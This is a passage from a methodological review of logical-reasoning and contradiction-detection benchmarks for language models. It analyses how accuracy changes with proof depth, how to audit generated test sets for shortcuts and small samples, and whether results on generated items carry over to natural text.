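Another approach is to change a sentence in the proof and check whether the model's answer changes too. Clark and colleagues tested their RuleTaker model this way on 5,904 provable statements from rule bases without negation. They removed one sentence at a time, producing about 114,000 altered items. The model correctly changed its answer from "true" to "false" 81% of the time when the removed sentence was necessary, and correctly kept its answer more than 99% of the time when the sentence was irrelevant.

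The model's 96.3% accuracy on all the altered items hides most of this weakness. About 82% of the removals took out an irrelevant sentence, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored about 82%. Items with a necessary premise removed therefore need a separate score. The designer of a contradiction test already has these items, because the prover checked them in the deletion test.

For LogicNLI, Tian and colleagues instead asked models about the intermediate steps of a proof. They trained models on items with up to five steps and tested them on items with six. For each item that a model answered correctly, they had it judge every intermediate conclusion as a separate statement. An item counted as fully correct only if the model judged all of these correctly.

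The results depended greatly on whether the dataset included the "paradox" label, which marks statements that the premises both prove and disprove. RoBERTa judged every step correctly for 53.1% of the items in the dataset with this label, but for only 0.9% in the dataset without it. The second dataset should have been easier, since its items have 15 sentences rather than 24. This supports Tian and colleagues' argument that having to look for two opposing proofs leaves less room for shortcuts.

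The gap may exaggerate the benefit. Tian and colleagues rewrote all the intermediate conclusions as positive statements, so a model that had relied on the word "not" would have lost its cue. Judging the steps separately also doesn't prove that a model used them to reach its original answer, because it could find the answer by a shortcut and still be able to judge each step when asked.

Adversarial attacks search for the changes that a model handles worst. Gaskell and colleagues trained a program to attack a version of RoBERTa by replacing facts with rules, negating the question or deleting sentences. The model was 99.3% accurate on the original items, but 28.6% of the attacks made it give a wrong answer, compared with 10.4% of random changes of the same kinds. More than 80% of the successful attacks also worked on a second model, so the two models shared weaknesses.

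The successful attacks suggested two shortcuts. The model often accepted a statement such as "Dave is big" if it appeared among the conditions of a rule, even though a condition is not a fact. It also often failed to change its answer when the program deleted the fact at the start of a long proof. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the model was searching backwards from the question and stopping too soon. A pair that breaks the proof's first link could detect this.

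An attack is informative only if the label is correct after the change. Gaskell and colleagues also tried two standard methods that replace words with synonyms, and these appeared to succeed 81% and 84% of the time. After a solver recomputed the labels, the rates fell to 22% and 10%. If "Mark is smart" becomes "Mark is intelligent", the solver would no longer apply a rule about Mark being smart. An ordinary reader probably still would, so neither label is entirely safe. A designer should exclude such items or replace a word everywhere it appears.

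Training on successful attacks raised the model's accuracy on attacked items from 71.4% to 96.9%. Those items came from the same attacking program, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of change. Similarly, the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on two kinds of problem did very well on both but failed on a third.

### An audit procedure

A designer can combine these methods into an audit and run it before testing any language model.

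The first step is to try to predict the labels from partial information. One classifier should see only the hypothesis, another only the premises, and a third only counts, such as how many facts, rules and negations there are and how many words the hypothesis shares with the premises. They should train on items from the same generator and then predict the labels of items from rule bases they haven't seen. Test builders should also write a rule by hand for each known pattern in the generator's output, as Chen and colleagues did for JustLogic. With three equally common labels and 1,000 independent test items, a score above about 36% suggests a cue.

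The designer should run these checks separately at each depth, because labels can be balanced overall but unbalanced at every depth. Suppose a test has 80 contradictions and 20 entailments at depth 1, and the reverse at depth 5. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 80% at depth 1 and 20% at depth 5, which would look like a severe failure on deeper items. Hypotheses containing "not" also need to be equally common for every label at each depth, and so does each sentence template. A neutral item can take the depth of the contradiction or entailment it is paired with.

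The designer should next build matched pairs by swapping words, and give credit only when a model answers both items correctly. A program that overlooks the difference between the items gives the same answer to both and earns no credit. Random guessing among three labels succeeds on one pair in nine on average. For each pair, the designer should also make a similar swap between two distractors, which leaves the label unchanged. A model that changes its answer after this swap is reacting to the edit rather than the proof.

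Finally, the designer should generate new versions of the test that each change one thing. The first could use new names and properties, as LogicNLI does for its test sets, and the second could use new sentence templates. If accuracy falls on either version, the model was probably relying on particular words or phrases. A third version should use a different sampling method, because new words alone would not have revealed the failure that Zhang and colleagues found. If the generator is public, developers can train models on its output, so the designer should keep at least one version private.

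## How accuracy changes as depth grows

Accuracy can fall with depth even if a model is equally good at every step, because a longer derivation gives it more chances to make a mistake. A test designer needs to know how large this drop would be before concluding that deep contradictions are difficult for another reason.

### A reference curve

Suppose a model makes each inference correctly with probability *s*, independently of the others, and guesses among *k* labels if any inference fails. At depth *d*, it completes the derivation with probability *s*^*d*, and its accuracy is:

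```
accuracy = s^d + (1 - s^d) / k
```

With *s* = 0.98, *d* = 5 and *k* = 3, the model completes 90.4% of derivations and guesses another 3.2% correctly, so its accuracy is about 94%. The table shows how accuracy changes with depth for three levels of reliability, with three labels.

| Depth | *s* = 0.90 | *s* = 0.98 | *s* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 72.7% | 93.6% | 99.7% |
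| 20 | 41.4% | 77.8% | 98.7% |
| 128 | 33.3% | 38.4% | 92.0% |

A designer can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate the value of *s* that would produce the accuracy measured at each depth. If *s* is about the same at every depth, compounding explains the fall in accuracy. If *s* decreases as depth increases, the steps are becoming less reliable.

All the assumptions behind the curve are doubtful. Errors are probably not independent, because some items have confusing wording that affects every step. Suppose a model is perfect on half the items and has *s* = 0.90 on the other half. At depth 1 it scores 96.7%, the same as a model with *s* = 0.95 on every item. At depth 20 the mixed model scores 71% and the uniform one 57%. A curve that levels off may therefore mean only that some items are easy at any depth.

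The exponent is also too small for proofs that branch. A proof of depth 3 can need seven rule applications, and a model with *s* = 0.98 would complete 87% of those proofs rather than the 94% predicted by an exponent of 3.

The assumption about guessing matters most for contradictions. A model that fails to complete a derivation may well answer "unknown" instead of guessing. With *s* = 0.98 at depth 20, a model that guesses after a failure scores 78% on every label. A model that answers "unknown" after a failure scores 67% on contradictions and entailments and 100% on neutral items. If the labels are equally common, both models average 78%, so distinguishing them requires separate scores for each label.

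### Models trained to follow rules

Clark and colleagues trained five copies of RoBERTa on RuleTaker questions up to different depths, then tested them all on questions up to depth 5. The models wrote no intermediate steps and answered only "true" or "false", so guessing would score 50%.

| Test depth | Trained at depth 0 | Trained up to 1 | Trained up to 2 | Trained up to 3 | Trained up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
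| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 57.9% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 36.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 23.1% | 71.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 11.4% | 43.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

The model trained at depth 0, which can only look up stated facts, seems to get steadily worse as depth increases. Clark and colleagues attribute its low scores to the mix of questions, since most of the deeper questions are about facts that the premises prove but do not state.

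The mix of statements also explains the shape of the accuracy curve. The share of unprovable statements, which a lookup model gets right, falls from 55% at depth 1 to 31%, 17% and 6% at depths 2, 3 and 4, and to almost zero at depth 5. The model's accuracy follows these shares closely. If it answered all the unprovable questions correctly, it must have scored only 4–11% on the others at every depth from 1 to 5, so its accuracy on those others drops suddenly at depth 1 and then stays nearly flat.

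The model trained up to depth 2 also fails suddenly. If errors compounded at a constant rate per step, its accuracy would fall only from 98.8% at depth 2 to 98.2% at depth 3. It actually scored 71.1% at depth 3, so compounding cannot be the cause. The model trained up to depth 3 still scored 97.6% at depth 5, but this may not mean it learned a general method, because a change in sampling alone greatly reduced the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' models on similar problems.

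Tian and colleagues found a different pattern on LogicNLI. They trained three models on problems with up to five steps and tested them on longer ones. Random guessing among the four labels would score 25%.

| Steps | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 55.9% | 68.3% | 65.4% |
| 6 | 30.6% | 53.7% | 45.9% |
| 7 | 30.6% | 49.9% | 43.2% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% |
| 9 | 30.6% | 46.3% | 38.8% |
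| 10 | 27.7% | 48.1% | 41.2% |

All three models did much worse at six steps, but their accuracy changed little after that. BERT's accuracy was already so low that it could barely fall further. RoBERTa's 53.7% accuracy at six steps implies a reliability of about 85% per step, which would give 40% at ten steps. Its actual score was 48.1%, so some of its correct answers probably did not depend on completing the chain. Neutral items may account for part of this, because they make up a quarter of the test and have no proof to complete.

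Longer sentences may also have contributed to the drop at six steps. The problems with more steps had the same number of sentences as the training problems, but their texts were about 35% longer on average.

### Right answers and right proofs

A model's answers can stay accurate as depth grows even when its reasoning gets worse. Tafjord and colleagues compared their ProofWriter model with PROVER, an earlier proof-writing model, after training both on questions up to depth 5. At depth 5, both models answered 99.3% of questions correctly. But the share of questions with a correct proof fell from 93.1% at depth 1 to 65.1% at depth 5 for PROVER, and from 98.7% to 86.4% for ProofWriter. A proof counted as correct only if it exactly matched one of the correct proofs, so a single wrong link made it fail.

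Tafjord and colleagues also compared two ways of producing a proof. The one-pass model writes its answer and then the whole proof. The step-by-step model writes one fact that follows from a single rule, adds it to the premises, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. It then checks whether the derived facts include the statement in question or its negation. The table gives results for the closed-world version after training on rule bases selected for depths up to 3.

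| Depth | One pass: answer | One pass: proof | Step by step: answer | Step by step: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 93.4% | 99.7% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.7% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 27.4% | 98.9% | 87.8% |

A model is very unlikely to guess an entire proof correctly, so the proof scores can be converted into reliability per step without correcting for guessing. Between depth 1 and depth 5, this reliability falls from 99.7% to 77% for the one-pass model but rises slightly, from 95% to 97%, for the step-by-step model. The step-by-step model makes more mistakes in shallow proofs, but the depth of the question barely affects its reliability per step because every inference it makes has depth 1.

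In the open-world version, the one-pass model answered 93.7% of the depth-5 questions correctly. That score alone would suggest that the model can make five inferences in succession, but only 35.1% of its proofs for these questions were correct.

The model gives its proof after its answer, and the proof may not describe how it reached that answer, so a wrong proof does not show that the model guessed. Tafjord and colleagues tested this by asking the one-pass model to confirm each step of its own proofs as a separate question. At depth 5, it produced a correct proof and confirmed every step for only 13.8% of closed-world questions.

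### Newer models at greater depths

Zheng and colleagues give some of the best evidence on recent models, because their benchmark, QMFOLBench, tests every combination of depth and width at 5, 10, 15 and 20, with 180 items for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.0% overall, and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort scored 97.4%. Both remained stable even at depth 20 and width 20. To reach 97% accuracy at depth 20, a model would have to be about 99.8% reliable at each step.

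Other models did lose accuracy. When depth and width both rose from 5 to 20, Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched on, lost 13. Because depth and width changed together, neither loss measures the effect of depth alone. Changing the subject from university life to mathematics, with the same logical structure, lowered DeepSeek's score by 19 points, more than the combined increase in depth and width did.

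Response time and token use can show differences in difficulty that don't appear in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that both grew with depth and width, and that they grew more steeply for most of the accurate models than for the weaker ones. GPT-5.4 was an exception. It averaged about 2,700 tokens per item, compared with 12,500 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If accuracy is close to 100% at every depth, plotting token use against depth may be more informative.

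Models score much lower on contradictions than they do overall. The table shows how they labelled the 960 items whose correct answer is "false", and how often they wrongly answered "false" on neutral items.

| Model | Contradictions found | Contradictions called "unknown" | Neutral items called "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 93.9% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
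| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 90.3% | 4.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.4% | 13.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 68.5% | 25.4% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.5% | 30.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.3% | 27.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 11.9% | 87.7% | 0.4% |

Models answered "unknown" for most of the contradictions they missed, which is consistent with their giving that answer after failing to complete a derivation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 98% of entailments but only 67.5% of contradictions. GPT-5.4 without reasoning almost never answered "false", which is not apparent from its overall accuracy of 60.3%.

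The form of the hypotheses may explain part of the gap between entailments and contradictions. Entailed hypotheses are typically general rules, such as that any food served hot is not sour, while contradicted ones typically claim that an exception exists, such as an animal that builds nests, has webbed feet and lacks stripes. To reject such a claim, a model must work out that the premises rule out the exception. GPT-5.4 with high effort answered "unknown" on the animal item because it found no proof that the animal existed and missed the proof that it could not. A designer should use the same form of hypothesis for every label, and simple hypotheses such as "Ana is exempt" might produce a smaller gap.

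### Larger sets of statements

*LogiConBench* measures difficulty mainly by the number of statements. In the simpler of its two tasks, a model judges whether a given combination of truth values is possible. The table compares sets of two and five statements, with 1,000 items of each size and no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Conflicts found, 2 statements | Conflicts found, 5 statements | Errors on consistent items, 2 statements | Errors on consistent items, 5 statements |
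|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 93.4% | 96.9% | 4.7% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 94.7% | 95.3% | 15.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1% | 93.8% | 38.3% | 65.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 44.6% | 2.4% | 59.5% | 4.9% |

As sets grew larger, the first four models made more errors on consistent items but got better at detecting real conflicts. Haiku did the opposite, calling almost every large set consistent. Averaging accuracy over both kinds of item would hide these shifts.

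Adding statements does not necessarily make a contradiction deeper, because two of five statements may conflict directly. A larger set also gives a model more chances to find such a pair. Some answers marked as errors on consistent items may be correct, because the labeling procedure can miss conflicts that involve several statements jointly. The leading models scored about 80% on harder items in *LogiConBench*, where a consistent and an inconsistent combination differed by only one truth value.

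In the task that asks for every possible combination, comparing scores is complicated because the answer gets longer as statements are added. When given worked examples that included reasoning, GPT-5 gave a fully correct list for 41% of sets with two statements, 51% with three, 30% with four and 16% with five. But the number of combinations to judge grows from four with two statements to 32 with five. If GPT-5 judged each combination independently, these scores would imply that its accuracy per combination rose from 80% with two statements to 94% with five, even though its score for the whole list fell.

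The closest result to a test of depth comes from choosing items whose statements are linked by short paths of logical relations. This raised GPT-5's average from about 34% to 58%, and Grok 4 Fast's from 12% to 31%. Choosing items with shorter statements instead left GPT-5 at about 34%. The number of relations a model had to combine therefore seems to have mattered more than sentence length, though items with short paths may also have fewer statements to keep track of.

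### A chain of 128 steps

Islam and colleagues tested much longer chains than anyone else discussed here. At 128 steps, all seven instruction-tuned models scored 100%. Most of the reasoning models scored at least 95%, but deepseek-r1:14b fell to 85% and deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b to 70%.

These scores are weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that always answered "True" would score 100% at every length. The instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, too few to spell out 128 inferences, so they must either have followed the chain internally or answered without following it. The test cannot distinguish these two cases, but adding chains with one missing link, where the correct answer is "Indeterminate", would make that possible.

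The study also cannot show that contradiction detection declines with depth, because all its conflicts have depth 2. Scores drop from near-perfect on 128-step chains to near zero on contradictions because the task and the correct answer change. If depth were the problem, scores should be higher on the contradictions, which are far shallower than the end of a 128-step chain.

### Answers with and without written reasoning

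A transformer language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token. A model that answers immediately must complete the derivation within those layers, while one that writes down an intermediate conclusion can use it as a new premise. A depth curve measured on immediate answers may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy when the model writes out its steps, or vice versa.

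Vompa and Tammet trained small models on problems up to depth 6 and compared their accuracy when they answered directly and when they wrote out the derivation first. With 8 layers, the models were less accurate when they answered directly. As the number of layers rose to 128, the gap closed on problems up to depth 6. Beyond depth 6, written reasoning was still better, so adding layers did not teach the models to answer directly at depths they had not seen.

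Training models to write out the steps also improved their accuracy when they answered directly. Vompa and Tammet trained some models to do both at once, without letting the direct answer draw on the written steps. In 8-layer models, this raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 19 points up to depth 6, but by only 5 points from depth 7 to 12. The benefit depended on the model having at least as many layers as the problem had steps.

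The table brings together the depths that models managed in each mode.

| Model | Mode | Depth in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Clark and colleagues | answer only | up to 3 | 97.6% at depth 5 |
| ProofWriter in one pass, Tafjord and colleagues | answer before proof | up to 3 | 95.4% at depth 4, 72.9% at depth 5 |
| ProofWriter step by step, Tafjord and colleagues | written steps | up to 3 | 98.9% at depth 5 |
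| 128-layer model, Vompa and Tammet | answer only | up to 6 | as good as written steps up to depth 6, worse beyond |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, Zheng and colleagues | written reasoning | general training | stable up to depth 20 |

The answer-only results all come from models trained on the same kind of problem, so they do not show how many steps a general-purpose model can make without writing them down. Zheng and colleagues' results do not show this either, because they compare more written reasoning with less. Switching reasoning off lowered overall accuracy from 97.4% to 60.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 90.9% to 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but this setting removes only the separate reasoning phase before the response. DeepSeek's response to one item in this mode still contained at least ten numbered steps.

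A cleaner test would give a model the same items twice. In one run, the designer would switch off the reasoning phase and allow the model to output only a label. In the other, the model could write as much as it needed. The designer should check the token counts to confirm that the first run contained no written steps. Both runs need neutral twins as well as contradictions, because otherwise a model that always answers "contradiction" could appear to make any number of inferences.

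### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a contradiction that the model labels as something else. A false alarm is an entailment or neutral item that the model labels as a contradiction. A depth curve should show both rates, because a model that answers "contradiction" more often as texts grow longer will miss fewer contradictions but raise more false alarms.

Responses without a valid label should be counted separately from wrong answers. In *LogiConBench*'s two-choice task, GPT-4o was right on 36.9% of consistent pairs and 29.0% of inconsistent ones. Guessing, or always giving the same answer, would average 50% across the two. Either GPT-4o was systematically wrong or, more likely, many of its responses did not contain an answer that the scoring program could parse.

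Truncated responses are a particular problem for depth curves because deeper items tend to need longer responses. Islam and colleagues exclude truncated responses from the accuracy figures so that running out of space is not mistaken for a failure to reason. This is reasonable, but it can leave a very small and unrepresentative sample. For phi-4-reasoning-plus, only 3 of the 20 chains with 128 steps produced a usable response. All three answers were correct, so its accuracy was 100%, but it would be 15% if truncated responses counted as wrong. Those three chains may also have been unusually easy for the model.

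The best solution is to raise the output limit until truncation is rare at every depth. If that is too expensive, the designer should publish the number of truncated responses at each depth and calculate accuracy both ways. For gpt-oss:20b, which had two truncated responses, accuracy ranges only from 90% to 100%.

### How many items each depth needs

Small samples make depth curves look more precise than they are. Islam and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for percentages near 0 or 100. If a model gets all *n* items right, the lower end of this interval is *n* / (*n* + 3.84).

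| Items, all answered correctly | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 44% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

A model with a true accuracy of 84% could therefore still score 20 out of 20. Under the reference curve, 84% accuracy at depth 5 would mean about 95% reliability per step, and accuracy would fall to about 55% at depth 20.

Small samples also make "breaking points" unreliable. Islam and colleagues define a model's breaking point as the first chain length at which its accuracy drops below 95%, which with 20 items means at least two errors. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 95% has a 26% chance of making at least two errors at any given length. Over the study's eight lengths, it has a 91% chance of appearing to break at least once, even if length has no effect on its accuracy. For most of the models, testing also stopped at the first such result, so there are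 no later scores to check it against.

It is better to test every depth and estimate the whole accuracy curve. A designer needs about 430 independent contradictions at each of two depths to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% between them. Using matched pairs of items that differ only in depth can reduce this number, because the designer can compare the answers within each pair.

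Confidence intervals are also too narrow when items share a rule base, as they do in RuleTaker. QMFOLBench has 60 contradictions for each combination of depth and width, but they appear to come from only three basic sets of rules, each presented in four topics and with five levels of distractors. If a model got 54 of the 60 right, the usual interval would run from 80% to 95%, but the true uncertainty would be larger. The designer should generate many separate rule bases at each depth and calculate intervals by resampling whole rule bases instead of single items.

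## Whether results carry over to natural text

A depth curve measured on generated sentences matters outside the test only if something similar holds for text that people write. This involves three separate questions: whether a model that solves generated items still solves them after someone rewords them, whether training on generated items improves results on human-written ones, and whether models that score well on generated contradictions also score well on contradictions in ordinary documents.

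A "yes" to one of these questions doesn't imply a "yes" to the others. For instance, a model could handle any rewording of Ana's rules and still miss the conflict between defused rockets and 100 injured workers, which depends on rules the text never states.

### Rewording generated items

Clark and colleagues tested rewording with ParaRules, a dataset of 40,000 questions about people and their attributes. Crowdworkers rewrote generated rules and groups of facts in their own words. For example, the facts that Alan is blue, rough and young became "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." The questions kept their original short form.

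The table compares a model trained only on template sentences, with questions up to depth 5, to a model trained on both templates and paraphrases. Guessing would score 50%.

| Depth | Trained on templates, tested on templates | Trained on templates, tested on paraphrases | Trained on both, tested on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85.8% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 48.6% | 98.2% |
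| 3 | 98.8% | 26.6% | 96.7% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 25.4% | 90.1% |

Over all depths, the template-trained model scored 66.6% on paraphrases and the other model scored 98.8%. The template-trained model had almost no trouble with depth when the sentences came from templates, so misread sentences could explain most of its steep fall on deep questions in the middle column. A proof of depth 4 needs at least five reworded pieces of text: a description of a person and four rules. If a model read each piece correctly 76% of the time and made no other mistakes, it would complete 25% of these proofs. The same rate would give 44% at depth 2 and 33% at depth 3, fairly close to the measured scores. This calculation ignores statements that have no proof, which are more common at shallow depths.

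If a model misreads some reworded sentences, its accuracy can fall with depth even when every inference is sound. To check for this, a designer can test each reworded sentence in a one-step problem and calculate how much the misreadings alone would lower accuracy at each depth.

The 98.8% score shows that a model can learn this style of paraphrase, since the test wordings did not appear in training. It is weaker evidence about natural language in general, because the training and test wordings came from the same crowdworking task. Some labels also depend on a generous reading. One worker wrote that Charlie has green teeth, and the dataset treats this as "Charlie is green". The sentence passed because an automatic check looked only for the right attributes. A strict reader applying the closed-world assumption would answer "true" to "Charlie is not green", and the dataset would mark that answer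 wrong. Clark and colleagues consider tolerance of such phrasing desirable, but acknowledge that it isn't strict deduction.

The template-trained models were also tested on hand-written rule bases, which had new words and new combinations of rules but kept the restricted "if someone is … then they are …" style. One was a well-known logic puzzle about birds, in which a bird can fly unless it is abnormal, and ostriches and wounded birds are abnormal. The other four were about electric circuits. The table includes the model that had learned only to look up stated facts.

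| Rule base | Rules | Questions | Lookup model | Model trained up to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, two wordings | 6 | 40 each | 80.0% on both | 97.5% and 100% |
| Circuit 1 | 5 | 162 | 77.8% | 96.9% |
| Circuit 2 | 6 | 180 | 70.0% | 98.3% |
| Circuit 3 | 11 | 624 | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| Circuit 4 | 12 | 4,224 | 91.9% | 76.7% |

The scores above 90% are less impressive because the lookup model's scores show that most of the questions required no chain of rules. On the largest circuit, the lookup model beat the model trained on the deepest questions. Still, the bird and circuit results suggest that these models had less trouble with new vocabulary than with new phrasing.

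### A disputed result on wording

Those models date from 2020, and current ones have seen far more varied language. *LogiConBench* includes a newer comparison, in which models list every possible combination of truth values for a set of statements. The basic statements were everyday facts in one version and claims that contradict common knowledge in another. For a third version, GPT-4o rewrote 1,000 items in more natural English, with instructions to preserve all the logical relations.

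According to the paper, these changes had little effect on the results, but its figures don't support this for most models. The table gives F1 scores for sets of three statements. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of listed combinations that are correct with the share of correct combinations that are listed. The scores for the original items come from prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Original items | Everyday facts | Counterfactual claims | Natural rewriting |
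|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

Only GPT-5 was unaffected by the rewriting. The other models' exact accuracy looks stable, but mainly because it was low in every version and had little room to fall. The paper also concludes that small models got clearly worse on the rewritten text, but in its tables Llama-3.1-8B's F1 rises from 0.33 to 0.47 for three statements.

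The figures may be unreliable. For all 14 models, precision, recall and F1 on the rewritten items are identical for sets of four and five statements, so the results for at least one set size must be a copying error. Until somebody repeats the experiment, its results are weak evidence either way. Anyone repeating it should also check the rewritten items, because the language model that rewrote them was instructed to preserve the logic but may not have done so.

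### Training on generated items

Several studies have trained models on generated logic problems and tested them on other material. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, describe a training set called FLD×2, which they built on four principles:

- The content of the statements should be arbitrary, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows. The program fills its templates from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words.
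- Some premises should be nearly sufficient. If a proof uses the rule "if F then H", the program may add the distractor "if F and G then H" and leave G unproved.
- The proofs should use many forms of inference and different numbers of steps. FLD×2 has about 50 forms and up to eight steps.
- Each logical form should appear in many different wordings.

Morishita and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on 100,000 of these problems, including the written proof steps, and tested them on 31 benchmarks. The results below are for the 70-billion-parameter version.

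| Benchmark | Source of the items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustLR | generated rules | 49.6% | 81.6% |
| LogicNLI | generated rules | 34.9% | 50.9% |
| FOLIO | logic problems written by people | 58.9% | 66.7% |
| LogiQA | civil service exams | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| RTE | pairs of natural sentences | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| MNLI | pairs of natural sentences | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| SNLI | pairs of natural sentences | 82.6% | 82.3% |

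The gains were largest on problems that resemble the training data and almost disappeared on ordinary sentence pairs, where scores were already high and there was less room to improve. Average gains were 6.2 points on coding, 3.3 on mathematics and 2.4 on natural language inference. None of the results give separate accuracy for contradictions.

Morishita and colleagues also tested the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model by removing one feature of the training set at a time. Training on problems with up to eight steps raised the average score on logic benchmarks from 42.8% to 52.2%, while training on one-step problems raised it to 51.5%. On natural language inference, the average rose from 65.4% to 70.7% with up to eight steps and to 69.6% with one. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on long derivations. Removing the distractors had a larger effect on the logic benchmarks, lowering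 the average to 49.9%.

Training on problems about invented facts can overwrite what a model knows about the world, so Morishita and colleagues used an optimiser that limits how far the parameters move from their starting values. Without it, the trained models did worse overall than models that hadn't been trained on these problems.

### Comparing generators by their effect on FOLIO

If training on one generator's problems helps more than training on another's, the first generator may be closer to the way people write. *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars* (Sileo, 2024) makes this comparison with DeBERTa, a small language model that had already been trained on natural language inference. Each version trained on a single source used 40,000 problems. Another version was trained on all 100,000 problems from Sileo's grammar together with problems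 from another generator, FLD.

The main test was *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022), which has 1,435 conclusions based on 487 sets of premises. Computer science students and researchers wrote them, starting about half from random Wikipedia pages and the rest from logical templates that they turned into realistic stories. Each sentence has a formal version, and a theorem prover checked the labels. The table shows the larger DeBERTa model's accuracy on FOLIO and on two more general inference datasets, ConTRoL and WANLI, without further training on them. ConTRoL requires combining several premises from a passage, while WANLI has shorter items that language models drafted and people revised.

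| Extra training | FOLIO | ConTRoL | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 49.6% | 66.2% |
| RuleTaker (open-world version) | 58.1% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| LogicNLI | 58.7% | 45.4% | 68.5% |
| FLD, an earlier version of FLD×2 | 60.9% | 44.0% | 68.0% |
| Sileo's grammar | 63.4% | 48.2% | 75.4% |
| Sileo's grammar and FLD | 78.2% | 42.2% | 65.2% |

Every generated dataset improved results on FOLIO and lowered them on ConTRoL. The combination that improved FOLIO results the most also lowered ConTRoL results the most. Gains on human-written logic problems therefore don't guarantee gains on ordinary passages, even when both tasks require several premises.

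The ranking of the generators is also uncertain. According to *FOL2NS* (2026), which uses FOLIO to train a system that turns logic into English, the validation set that Sileo used has only 203 conclusions. A score near 60% on so few items has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the difference between Sileo's grammar and FLD could be chance. The true margin is wider because several conclusions share each set of premises. The same problem affects a smaller experiment in which Sileo replaced realistic phrases such as "enjoys wildlife photography" with single adjectives. The smaller model's FOLIO score fell from 64.4% to 62.4%, a difference of about four items.

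FOLIO is also an imperfect stand-in for natural text. Its reviewers added any common-sense premises the writers had left out, such as the fact that friendship is mutual. This made the labels provable, but it removed one of the main differences between generated and ordinary prose.

The dataset's count of premises also doesn't measure depth. One set of five premises lists six types of wild turkey and states that Tom, a wild turkey, belongs to none of the first five. Concluding that Tom is the sixth type requires all five premises, but the conclusion "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey", labeled "false", directly contradicts one of them.

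### Other training experiments

An earlier experiment covered more kinds of natural text. Li, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *To What Extent Do Natural Language Understanding Datasets Correlate to Logical Reasoning?*, trained BERT on RuleTaker and measured how this affected its accuracy on 11 datasets of human-written questions and sentence pairs. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 78.9% on SNLI, from 64.2% to 70.6% on MNLI and from 55.4% to 65.4% on QASC, a set of science questions that require combining two facts. It rose by at most 3.2 points on the other eight datasets, including ReClor, which comes from exams that test logical reasoning.

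This does not show that the model learned to follow chains of rules. RuleTaker also trains a model to compare a statement with a passage and answer true or false, the format Li and colleagues used for every test. A control group trained on shallow true-or-false questions would have separated the two effects. The study also merged contradiction and neutral into one label, so it provides no evidence about contradictions in particular.

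More recent results from *LogiConBench* are mixed. Training on 1,000 of its items raised Llama-3-8B's score on LogicNLI from 28.5% to 47.5%, but Mistral-7B's stayed at 26%. On the exam questions in LogiQA, Llama gained 5.6 points, Qwen-2.5-7B gained 2.2 and Mistral lost 1. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded models for correct answers, improved Llama's LogiQA score by 2.5 points but lowered its scores on mathematics and general knowledge by more than 4 points each.

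### Predicting results on real documents

A test set can be useful for evaluation even if training on it doesn't help, as long as the models that do best on it also do best at finding contradictions in reports, contracts or news articles. Researchers could check this directly by scoring many models on both kinds of material and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores.

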